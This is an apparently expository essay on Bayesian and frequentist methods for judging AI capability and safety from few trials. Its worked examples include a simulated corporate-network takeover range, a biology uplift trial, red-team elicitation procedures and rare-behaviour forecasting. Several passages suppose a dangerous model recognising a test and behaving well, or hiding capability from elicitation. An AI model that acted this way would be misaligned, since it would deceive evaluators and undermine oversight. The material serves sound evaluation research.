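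The third claim divides the spread in two. Before the test, rates above 0.9 have 10 per cent of the weight. Five successes multiply the weight on each rate p by p⁵, and the share above 0.9 becomes

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

The odds that the claim is true have risen by a factor of 7.9, from 1:9 to about 0.88:1. Jeffreys would call that substantial evidence, but the claim is still slightly more likely to be false than true. An agent with a true success rate of 80 per cent would get five out of five about a third of the time.

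Most of the Bayes factor of 7.9 comes from ruling out low rates. If a second evaluator already knows that the agent's rate is at least 70 per cent and spreads the prior weight evenly between 70 and 100 per cent, the same five successes give a Bayes factor of only 2.3. Yet the second evaluator ends with a 53 per cent probability that the rate exceeds 90 per cent, which is higher than the first evaluator's because the second started with more confidence. A reader who sees only the Bayes factors would wrongly think that the second evaluator has the weaker case for relying on the agent.

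If every success rate from 0 to 1 has equal prior weight, a system must succeed 28 times in a row before there is a 95 per cent probability that its success rate is above 90 per cent. If it fails once, it needs 45 attempts, including the failure.

The Bayes factor of 1.4 in the fourth row is for any difference between the two agents. If the evaluator assumes that the rates differ, the probability that the first agent is better is 91 per cent. As in the golfers' example, the data can be fairly informative about which agent is better but almost useless for deciding whether there is a difference.

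### Ten attempts at a simulated network

In April 2026, AISI reported results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a cyber range called The Last Ones. The range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later AISI tested a newer version, which completed the range in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026).

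The first completion showed that a model can finish the range, but not how often. With equal prior weight on all completion rates, three completions in ten attempts give a 95 per cent interval of 11 to 61 per cent, and favour a rate below one half over one above it by 7.8 to 1. For the newer version, the interval is 31 to 83 per cent, and the data favour a rate above one half by only 2.6 to 1.

The doubling from three to six looks like clear progress. To test it, let the null hypothesis give both versions the same unknown rate, with equal weights from 0 to 1, and let the alternative give each version its own rate, with the same equal weights and no connection between the two. For k₁ successes in n₁ attempts and k₂ in n₂, with totals K and N, the Bayes factor is

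BF10 = (N + 1) · C(N, K) / [(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) · C(n₁, k₁) · C(n₂, k₂)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. For three in ten against six in ten, this gives 1.2.

Part of the reason is dilution, since it is unrealistic to treat the rates for two versions of one model as independent. But a more realistic prior would not help much, because the data are only 2.5 times as likely under the best-fitting pair of rates, 0.3 and 0.6, as under the best-fitting shared rate, 0.45. If the proportions stayed the same, each version would need about 40 attempts for BF10 to reach 10.

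However, few people would propose that a newer version has exactly the same success rate as the old one. If the two rates differ, the probability that the newer version is better is 90 per cent, but it could still be anywhere from roughly 12 percentage points worse to 60 points better.

The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. The Decoder describes this range as a simulation of an industrial control system and reports that no model, including the earlier version of Mythos, had completed it before. Being the first to complete it does not prove that the newer version is more capable. If the earlier version also had ten attempts, its failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 per cent, and BF10 for a difference is 1.6.

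The number of steps finished in each attempt provides information that the count of full completions leaves out. Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps in April, so many of the unsuccessful attempts must have got through many of the steps. But an evaluator cannot treat ten attempts as 320 independent trials, because an agent that is stuck at one step never reaches the later ones. The attempts must also run under similar conditions to be comparable. An AISI chart that The Decoder reproduces shows progress on The Last Ones rising steeply with the number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, so a version with a larger token budget could do better without being more capable.

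### A trial of help with laboratory work

Some capabilities are judged by how much a system helps a person, which an uplift trial measures by comparing people who have the system with people who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public uplift trial in a physical laboratory. The trial tested whether language models help beginners with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence, which biosecurity researchers worry about.

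The trial had 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and was given goals but no protocols. The judges did not know which group a sample came from.

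The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 participants with models succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The formula used for the cyber range gives these counts a BF01 of 9.8, close to strong evidence that the models made no difference. But under the alternative hypothesis, the formula treats the two groups' success rates as independent and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, which predicts an average difference of 33 percentage points. The result is mainly evidence against differences that large, which were never likely on a task that so few beginners can complete. If both rates are instead assumed equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent, BF01 drops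 to 2.0.

Someone who expects a specific amount of help can test that amount. The next table compares no effect with three fixed uplifts. Under both hypotheses in each row, the internet-only success rate is equally likely to take any value that stays at or below 100 per cent when multiplied by that row's uplift.

| Uplift in the success rate | BF01 in favour of no effect |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.9 |
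| 2-fold | 3.9 |
| 3-fold | 15 |

The trial is therefore strong evidence against a threefold uplift, moderate evidence against a doubling, and very weak evidence against a 1.5-fold uplift. Its main outcome supports the summary "no effect found" but not "no uplift". *Replication of null results*, an article on how to interpret repeated studies that find nothing, makes the same distinction by treating a Bayes factor (BF01) well above 1 as evidence that there is no effect and one near 1 as inconclusive.

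Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 per cent. At the rate they observed in the internet-only group, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with a 90 per cent chance of detecting a 1.5-fold uplift from that rate would need roughly 1,200 people in each group.

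The other results lean towards a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without. With independent uniform spreads, BF01 is 1.2, so this result favours neither hypothesis. If there is a difference, though, the probability that the models helped is about 96 per cent. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked.

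Hong and colleagues also fitted a model to all the tasks together, allowing tasks to vary in difficulty and participants to vary in skill. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than the main one. It is still the more useful guide for policy, because it shows that the trial is compatible with a somewhat lower success rate, no effect or a doubling. They think it probably excludes an average uplift above 2.6-fold.

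These results apply to mid-2025 models used by beginners with four hours of training. About 40 per cent of the participants with access to a model never uploaded an image for it to examine. The researchers warn against treating their estimate as the worst case for newer models, or for systems with extra tools built around them.

### Estimates that behave badly in small evaluations

The uplift trial is a good argument for reporting an estimate and an interval instead of a test. The same nine successes give BF01 values of 9.8 and 2.0, which could lead a reader to different conclusions, whereas the interval from 0.24 to 2.62 makes the lack of information obvious. But the most common kind of interval is unreliable in small samples.

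Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examine intervals based on the central limit theorem, the result that averages of many independent observations are approximately normal. The usual 95 per cent interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If every attempt succeeds, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval has zero width. The table compares this method with two that Bowyer and colleagues recommend: the Wilson interval, a standard correction from 1927, and the Bayesian interval that gives equal prior weight to all rates.

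| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% to 100% | 57% to 100% | 54% to 99.6% |
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% | 11% to 61% |
| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% | 31% to 83% |

The two recommended methods give nearly the same interval, although only one of them uses a prior. For a single success rate, then, the prior's spread affects the interval much less than it affects a Bayes factor.

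Bowyer and colleagues tested the methods on simulated evaluations of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, where they knew the true success rate. Even with 100 questions, 95 per cent intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate only 92.5 per cent of the time. The popular bootstrap method, which resamples the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They have no objection to the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but they argue that the other methods are as easy to use and do no worse there, so an evaluator never needs to decide how many questions are enough for the approximation.

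Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against using the bootstrap in small evaluations and prioritises estimates and intervals over tests. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method automatically for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. It reports no statistics for those with fewer than 15, partly because false positives are hardest to control at about that size. This is a cautious default for users who will not check the assumptions. However, it would withhold the interval of 11 to 61 per cent for AISI's ten attempts, which is wide but still useful to readers.

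A few hard tasks can dominate an estimate. Evaluators sometimes summarise an agent by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the odds of success halve whenever the length doubles, and an agent completes two of four 16-hour tasks. The estimated horizon is 16 hours. With equal prior weight on every success rate, its 95 per cent interval runs from about 3 to 93 hours. If the agent completes all four, the lower end rises to about 15 hours and the upper end to more than 3,000. That upper figure comes almost entirely from that prior and the assumed curve, because the agent failed none of the tasks. Hundreds of one-hour tasks would narrow the interval only to the extent that the curve keeps the same shape at longer lengths.

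Tasks from too few sources make the interval too narrow, as clustered red-team prompts do. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this with a set of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 percentage points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Ordinary 95 per cent intervals for the second design contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time.

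The loss varies widely between benchmarks. On a coding benchmark whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. Resampling whole projects instead of single tasks is a standard correction, but with two projects the resulting intervals contained the true score only 53 per cent of the time, and with one project they never did. An evaluation with one source has no information about how much sources differ, so that information has to come from a prior or, as Qiu suggests, from earlier results on the same benchmark.

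### Sharing information between tasks

Most evaluations contain several related tasks, and an evaluator can use the results on each task to inform the estimates for the others. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from the UK AI Security Institute for doing this with hierarchical models. In these models, each task has its own success rate, and the rates come from a shared distribution estimated from all the data. The estimate for a task with few attempts then moves towards the average of similar tasks, and the fewer the attempts, the further it moves. This is called partial pooling, and Luettgau and colleagues say it keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, which matters because one attempt at an agent task can cost hundreds of dollars.

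Suppose an agent succeeds in all five trials of a task, and its success rates on similar tasks average 60 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. A beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4 describes that spread. Using it as the prior, the probability that the agent's success rate on this task exceeds 90 per cent is only 4 per cent after the five successes. If the prior instead gives equal weight to every possible success rate, the probability is 47 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but the one with equal weights leaves out the agent's record on similar tasks.

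Partial pooling has a drawback when the exceptional result is the one that matters. If an agent is mediocre at most cyber tasks and excellent at one dangerous technique, a hierarchical model will at first pull its estimated success rate for that technique down toward its average, as if some of the successes were luck. More attempts at that task will correct the estimate, but an evaluator with only five attempts should also report the unpooled figure.

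Not pooling the questions has its own drawback. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, score models with a method called Bayes@N, which by default gives each question its own uniform prior. Suppose a model answers each of 15 questions correctly five times out of five, for 75 correct answers out of 75. The method estimates 6/7 for each question, and so an average of only 86 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. The estimate is this low because 15 independent uniform priors, although each looks neutral by itself, together amount to a confident prior belief that the average is close to one half.

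Hariri and colleagues use the method mainly to rank models. The pull towards one half doesn't distort the ranking, because it affects all models alike, and they prove that uniform spreads give the same ranking as average accuracy. The method adds a statement of uncertainty. They mainly criticise pass@k, a popular measure of the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k is suited to judging whether a system can do a task at all, but it is a poor guide to the other three claims. If the two versions of Mythos really had success rates of 0.3 and 0.6 on AISI's range, their pass@10 scores would be 97 and 99.99 per cent.

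They also propose declaring no winner when the two models' intervals overlap. This rule is strict, because when two 95 per cent intervals of equal width just touch, the probability that the higher-scoring model is better is already about 99.7 per cent. Such caution suits a public leaderboard, but a safety team deciding whether a new version is more dangerous than the last should calculate the probability directly, as Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

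Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal either. They support equivalence only if they are narrower than any difference that would matter. Luettgau and colleagues list full overlap as grounds for concluding that the rates are equivalent. In the biology trial, the Wilson intervals for the two groups almost coincide, at 2 to 13 per cent and 3 to 14 per cent, but the data are very weak evidence against a 1.5-fold uplift.

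An average success rate is not enough to support a claim that an agent is reliable across a whole set of tasks. An agent that averages 90 per cent on ten tasks may succeed nine times in ten on every task, or always succeed on nine tasks and never on the tenth. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate how many tasks exceed a chosen reliability level. They calculate the probability that each task's rate is above the level, then use these probabilities to derive a distribution for the total. With uniform spreads and five successes in five on each of 15 tasks, the expected number above 90 per cent is only seven. As with the 86 per cent average, this figure is low because each task has a separate spread, so the 75 successes do not count together. Kher and colleagues assume this independence for simplicity and mention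 modelling the dependence between prompts as future work.

An evaluation that compares a model with other systems can also use those systems' earlier results. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, first gave 50 questions to six OpenAI models, ten times each, to estimate how likely each model was to answer each question correctly. They then used a new model's answers to calculate a probability for each of the seven ranks it could take among the six. A correct answer to a question that only the best models solve raises the new model's likely rank more than a correct answer to an easy one. With 20 questions, the most likely rank had a probability of at least 65 per cent. With ten or fewer, it fell below 50 per cent, so ten questions were usually too few to rank a model even with this extra information about each question.

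### When a point null is still the right question

The strongest practical reason to estimate an effect is that most decisions depend on its size. Luettgau and colleagues give the example of a safety policy that takes effect when a model answers more than 25 per cent of a benchmark correctly. Nobody would regard 24.9 per cent as harmless and 25.1 per cent as dangerous. If an evaluator reports a probability for each range of rates, the people responsible can weigh the risk, but a test of whether the rate is exactly 25 per cent would not help them do this.

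Some statisticians argue that estimation can replace Bayes factors altogether. *With Bayesian estimation one can get all that Bayes factors offer* (Tendeiro and Kiers, 2022) starts from a "spike-and-slab" prior, which puts some probability exactly on the null value and spreads the rest over other values. The posterior probability on the spike serves the same purpose as a Bayes factor, and the rest of the posterior shows how large the effect may be. The paper shows that a tall, narrow block of probability density around the null value can replace the spike, so the whole analysis becomes estimation.

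This is a better report than a Bayes factor alone, but the analyst still has to choose the slab. If the spike for "no uplift" in the biology trial has a prior probability of 50 per cent, the trial raises it to 91 per cent when the slab covers rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and to 66 per cent when the slab covers rates from 0 to 20 per cent. These probabilities are equivalent to the Bayes factors of 9.8 and 2.0.

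Estimation without a spike at the null value gives that value zero probability from the start, so an interval that excludes it is not a test of it, as Wagenmakers and colleagues warn. Suppose a model answers nine of 20 four-choice questions correctly, where guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. With equal prior weight on every success rate, the 95 per cent interval is 26 to 66 per cent, which excludes guessing. Yet BF10 against guessing is only 1.8, or 2.3 if the alternative allows only rates above 25 per cent.

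That difference matters only if the exact value is a serious possibility. It is one on a multiple-choice test, as in the guessing task, if the position of the right answer is random. It is also one when a customer suspects that a company has quietly replaced the model behind a service. If the company has changed nothing, the success rates before and after are identical, so "no change" should have its own prior probability.

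The two versions of Mythos are a different case, because everyone knows that the model changed. The uplift trial is less clear-cut. A language model might conceivably give people no useful help with a task that depends on manual skill, but the models in the trial sometimes saved time and sometimes supplied wrong DNA sequences, and those effects are very unlikely to cancel out to exactly zero. Policymakers need to know whether the uplift is large enough to act on. They could choose the smallest uplift that would justify action before the trial starts, and the analyst could then report the probability that the true uplift exceeds it.

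## How to get more evidence from few trials

When one attempt at a task costs hundreds of dollars, an evaluator may be able to afford only ten. To learn more from them, the evaluator can choose a test on which dangerous and acceptable models behave very differently, stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient, test a long task in parts, or measure how close a model came to failing and extrapolate. Each method replaces missing data with an assumption, and the result can be badly wrong if the assumption is false.

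### Tests that separate the hypotheses better

Fixed sets of prompts are weak tests for rare failures, and an expert who spends a day trying to break the model may provide a much better one. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for clean prompts to procedures of this kind. Let q1 be the probability that one run of the procedure elicits the behaviour if the model's risk is elevated, and q0 the same probability if its risk is acceptable. A run that elicits nothing then provides

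κ = |log2[(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]|

bits of evidence, where each bit doubles the odds. If q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.1, one such run provides 3.17 bits, a Bayes factor of 9 in favour of acceptable risk. About 4,400 clean prompts would be needed for the same evidence if the elevated rate were 1 in 1,000 and the acceptable rate half of that. Three independent runs give a factor of 729. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of any real procedure.

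The table compares four pairs of rates.

| q1 | q0 | Bayes factor if one run elicits nothing | Bayes factor if one run elicits the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 for acceptable risk | 9 for elevated risk |
| 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.5 for acceptable risk | 1.06 for elevated risk |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 2 for acceptable risk | 500 for elevated risk |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 for acceptable risk | 2 for elevated risk |

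The procedure in the second row succeeds as often against a dangerous model as the one in the first, but it also succeeds against most acceptable models, so neither a success nor a failure is informative. Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, which corresponds to q1 alone, so readers cannot tell from it which row applies. The procedure in the third row almost never raises a false alarm, so a success is strong evidence of danger, but it misses half of the dangerous models, so a failure is weak evidence of safety.

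To estimate q1, an evaluator needs a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, because nobody knows yet whether the model under test has it. If the procedure fails to elicit the capability from the control, its failure on the model under test is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

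The control runs are also a small sample. Suppose a procedure succeeds in nine of ten runs on the control, and the evaluator starts with equal weight on all values of q1. With q0 still at 0.1, one null result on the new model gives a Bayes factor of 5.4 instead of 9, and three give 66 instead of 729. The gap grows because the ten control runs have not ruled out lower values of q1, which make three null results much more probable.

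The new model must also respond to the procedure as the control did. If a dangerous model had a 10 per cent chance of recognising the test and behaving well in every run, three null results would give a Bayes factor of only 7.2, even if q1 were known to be 0.9 when the model did not recognise the test. More runs on the same control do not help with this.

The other rate, q0, is harder to estimate because it requires models known to be acceptable. If an evaluator can only put an upper limit on q0, using that limit in the formula gives a lower limit on the evidence from a null result.

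### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

Evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance, although some results become clear long before the end. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after every trial and stops when the ratio crosses an upper or lower boundary.

Suppose a test compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 100 and stops when the odds reach 20 to 1 for either rate. Each clean trial multiplies the odds for the lower rate by 1.009, and each failure divides them by 10. If there are no failures, the test ends in favour of the lower rate after 332 trials. One failure postpones that result by about 255 trials. Two failures within the first 179 trials end the test in favour of the higher rate.

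If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, this test takes about 420 trials on average. That is about a third fewer than a fixed test with similar error rates, which needs 628 trials and allows up to two failures. The reduction is consistent with the figure of up to 40 per cent that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give for their sequential test. The earlier test of 299 trials could not be passed after a single failure, but a sequential test continues after a failure until the odds are high or low enough to stop.

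An analyst who cannot name two exact rates can monitor a Bayes factor with a composite alternative instead. The probability of misleading evidence is still at most 1/k, however often the analyst checks, but dilution still delays the stopping point. Both methods assume that the trials are independent and that the failure rate is the same throughout. If the test begins with easy tasks, it may stop before reaching any of the hard ones.

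*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, presents a different kind of stopping rule. Its software, optstop, stops testing when a 97 per cent credible interval for the model's performance becomes narrower than a chosen width, by default 5 percentage points, and does not compare hypotheses. It applies this rule to each question, which the evaluation may repeat several times, and to the whole set of questions, using a hierarchical model for the set. A second rule stops testing when further trials barely narrow the interval.

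Pilditch tested optstop on nine evaluations, which used three kinds of score at low, medium and high levels of performance. Each had about 200 questions repeated ten times. All of them ran to the end while the software recorded where it would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the trials, and between 59 and 84 per cent for ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. The scores at the stopping point differed from the full scores by 0.6 percentage points on average and by 2.2 at most.

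Those savings are relative to a plan of 2,000 trials, and Pilditch warns that evaluations with fewer planned trials will save less. An evaluation of ten attempts will save nothing, because ten attempts never produce an interval as narrow as 5 points. The intervals may also be narrower than they should be. In a simulation of the hierarchical model for right-or-wrong scores, nominal 94 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time.

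Stopping once the interval is narrow enough is most dangerous when successes are rare, because a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. With equal prior weight on all success rates, 68 failures in a row give a 97 per cent interval less than 5 points wide. A model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has an even chance of failing all 68. The interval correctly includes 1 per cent, but an evaluator who wanted to know whether the model can ever do the task has stopped too early.

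To guard against this, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five when the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, so the true width must fall below 1 point. In the simple calculation above, that takes 348 failures in a row. A model with a 1 per cent success rate would fail that many times in a row only 3 per cent of the time, but a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would still do so 71 per cent of the time.

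None of the nine evaluations triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5 per cent. Pilditch tested it separately on synthetic data with an actual success rate of 0.65 per cent. Without the safeguard, the software stopped after 120 trials and estimated the rate at 2.7 per cent. With it, the software continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8 per cent. But this test switched the safeguard on below 10 per cent instead of the default 1 per cent. The early estimate of 2.7 per cent lies between those thresholds, so the default setting might not have prevented the early stop.

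### Testing a long task in parts

Many dangerous tasks have several stages, and an agent that rarely passes any one of them will almost never pass all of them in a row. Evaluators can therefore test each stage, or milestone, separately by starting the agent from a prepared state. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what evaluators can conclude when the agent fails every trial in such a test.

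Their example comes from a 2024 evaluation in which Mary Phuong and colleagues tested two of Google's Gemini models on a task with four milestones. Each model failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. If a model had instead failed 40 runs of the complete task, the upper limit on its success rate would be 8.8 per cent, at 97.5 per cent confidence. With the 40 failures divided among the milestones, the worst case consistent with the record is a model that passes each milestone 8.8 per cent of the time. It would then pass all four in a row only once in about 16,600 runs. (Phuong and colleagues, who gave equal prior weight to every success rate at each milestone, reported a limit just below 1 in 2,700.)

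In use, an agent can try many times, so the risk also depends on what it loses when it fails. Suppose every failure sends it back to the start. To finish, it needs four successes in a row, and in B attempts such a sequence can end in B − 3 places. Each attempt here is one try at one milestone. The probability of finishing is therefore at most

(B − 3) × 0.0881⁴

which stays below 1 per cent for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk raises this to 185.

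If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed, it needs only four successes in total, with any number of failures between them. In the worst case, its probability of finishing is then 0.8 per cent in ten attempts and 1.2 per cent in 11. Under this assumption, the same 40 failures therefore support a limit of 1 per cent for only ten attempts, compared with 169 under the other assumption.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-milestone task, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase progress and about 16 million if they do not. Many real agents keep some progress because they can save files and notes. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, later agents used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left behind.

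Multiplying the milestone rates also requires that no attempt in real use is more likely to succeed than the test measured, whatever happened before it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a shared cause can break this condition. Suppose that in 8.8 per cent of campaigns the agent happens to find an approach that makes every step succeed, and in all others every step fails. A test that starts afresh from a prepared state each time would find a success rate of 8.8 per cent at each milestone. Multiplying those rates predicts that the agent would complete the whole task once in 16,600 campaigns, but it would do so in 8.8 per cent of them. So nearly all of the gain over testing 40 complete runs comes from ruling out this kind of dependence.

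The calculation also fails if the agent can skip a milestone or find another route, or if the prepared states are harder to work from than the ones it would reach by itself. The test cannot detect any of these problems. They deserve some concern because Højmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that estimates built from milestones can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

### Forecasting from the largest risks observed

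A clean answer to a prompt may not show how close the model came to failing. A prompt that makes the model fail once in 10,000 samples is more dangerous than one that makes it fail once in a billion, but a single sample from either would almost certainly be clean. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the behaviour being tested its elicitation probability. They use the largest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the largest among many more queries.

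The forecast relies on extreme value theory, which describes the highest values in large samples. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. For many distributions, the negative logarithm of Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extrapolate it to larger n.

Suppose Q(100) is 1 in a million and Q(1,000) is 1 in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, the odds go from 1 in 10^6 to 1 in 10^4, so the exponent falls by a third. If each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another third, Q(10,000) is about 1 in 460 and Q(100,000) about 1 in 60. The forecast is sensitive to its starting values. If Q(1,000) were 1 in 32,000 instead, Q(100,000) would be about 1 in 340.

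Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The behaviours included giving out dangerous chemical or biological information. For specific harmful answers, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. A forecast that is too low makes a model seem safer than it is, and this happened 34 per cent of the time with the new method and 72 per cent with the simpler one.

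They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. These errors are large, but many of the true probabilities were so small that an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would have produced no failures.

The computation required depends on access to the model. Anyone who can read its output probabilities can calculate the probability of one exact answer in a single pass. To measure the probability of any harmful answer, Jones and colleagues had to sample each of 10,000 queries 100 times, and sometimes 500 times, which is at least a million answers. The method therefore reduces the number of different queries needed, but not necessarily the number of answers. The average error in this more realistic setting was a factor of only 1.5.

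These forecasts all assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that distribution, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. But a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six powers of ten, about twice the range they describe testing. In one of their experiments, the method's tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the forecast.

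### Making rare behaviour common

An evaluator can also alter the model so that it misbehaves often, then correct for the alteration with importance sampling. The evaluator samples answers from the altered model and weights each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original failure rate. If the original model fails once in 100,000 answers and the altered model once in ten, 100 samples from the altered model will contain about ten failures, while 100 from the original would almost certainly contain none.

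Angell and colleagues (2026) build altered models for this purpose by activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity. They also blend the altered model's predictions with the original's for the first few words of an answer, then use the original alone for the rest.

The method gives a good estimate only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose a behaviour takes two forms, and the original model produces one nine times as often as the other. If the altered model produces only the less common form, the estimate will be ten times too low. Taking more samples will not correct the error, and the evaluator cannot detect it from the samples.

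In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem is. They collected a billion short answers from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to get real examples of behaviours as rare as 1 in 100,000. They compared these with examples from various altered models, including steered ones. No method was accurate with little compute. Those that used special instructions or steering stopped improving after about 100,000 uses of the model and remained far from the true distribution. Training the model on real examples of the behaviour worked better, but it took about a million uses to catch up with those methods.

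That requirement largely removes the advantage over direct sampling. A million ordinary answers would contain about ten examples of a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 100,000, enough to estimate the rate to within a factor of about two. Blending the altered and original models greatly reduced the mismatch when it was large, but it did not make the other training methods better than this one.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare behaviour by breaking it into a series of more common events. If one prompt in ten produces an unusually long answer, one in ten of those produces a much longer one, and one in ten of those produces an extreme one, the extreme case has a probability of 1 in 1,000. The evaluator estimates each step separately and searches for new prompts near those that reached the previous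 level. The paper used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often ten open models and two commercial ones gave excessively long answers. It also studied repetitive answers in the open models.

This approach requires a behaviour that comes in degrees. Length does, but Xun and colleagues point out that an agent either tries to break into a website or does not, so there are no intermediate levels. Eshra and colleagues also drew their prompts from an artificial distribution, built from the way a second model represents words, so they warn that their probabilities are suitable for comparing models but do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

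For still rarer events, Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a particular word would be the top prediction of very small models with one, two or four layers. The true rates ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Importance sampling over the input text often found no examples and estimated the rate as zero, which is no more informative than seeing no events in ordinary trials. Their method, which works through successive levels of the model's internal activity, was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. An older method could do better when underestimates counted much more heavily, because it tended to overestimate. An evaluator who fears missing a catastrophe may therefore reasonably prefer the older, more biased method.

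Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, avoid extrapolation by searching for harmful answers to one prompt and adding up the probabilities that the model assigns to those they find. If those answers really are harmful, the true rate is at least this sum, whatever the search missed. This can prove that a model is more dangerous than a developer claims, but not that it is safe, because a poor search also produces a low sum.

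### Testing the added assumption

Doubt about an assumption limits the evidence any of these methods can provide, just as the possibility that a model recognises a test does. If a dangerous model has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result because the assumption is false, the Bayes factor in favour of safety cannot exceed 20, even if the formula gives 729. At that point, it is better to spend the remaining budget on checking the assumption than on repeating the test.

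Evaluators can check some assumptions on tasks where the answer is already known. To test the milestone method, they could take an easier task that the agent sometimes completes and compare the agent's success rate in full runs with the product of its milestone rates. If the product is 1 per cent and the agent completes five of 100 full runs, the data favour a true rate of 5 per cent over 1 per cent by about 60 to 1. That would be strong evidence against multiplying the rates. A close match would support the method on that task, but the harder task might still have a shortcut that the easier one lacks.

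In a positive control, each model counts as one trial, however many times it is run. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 5 per cent of capable models would hide their capability from a procedure, an evaluator would need to test 59 independent control models and find that none hid it. Different versions of one model would not count as independent, and few evaluators are likely to have 59 unrelated models.

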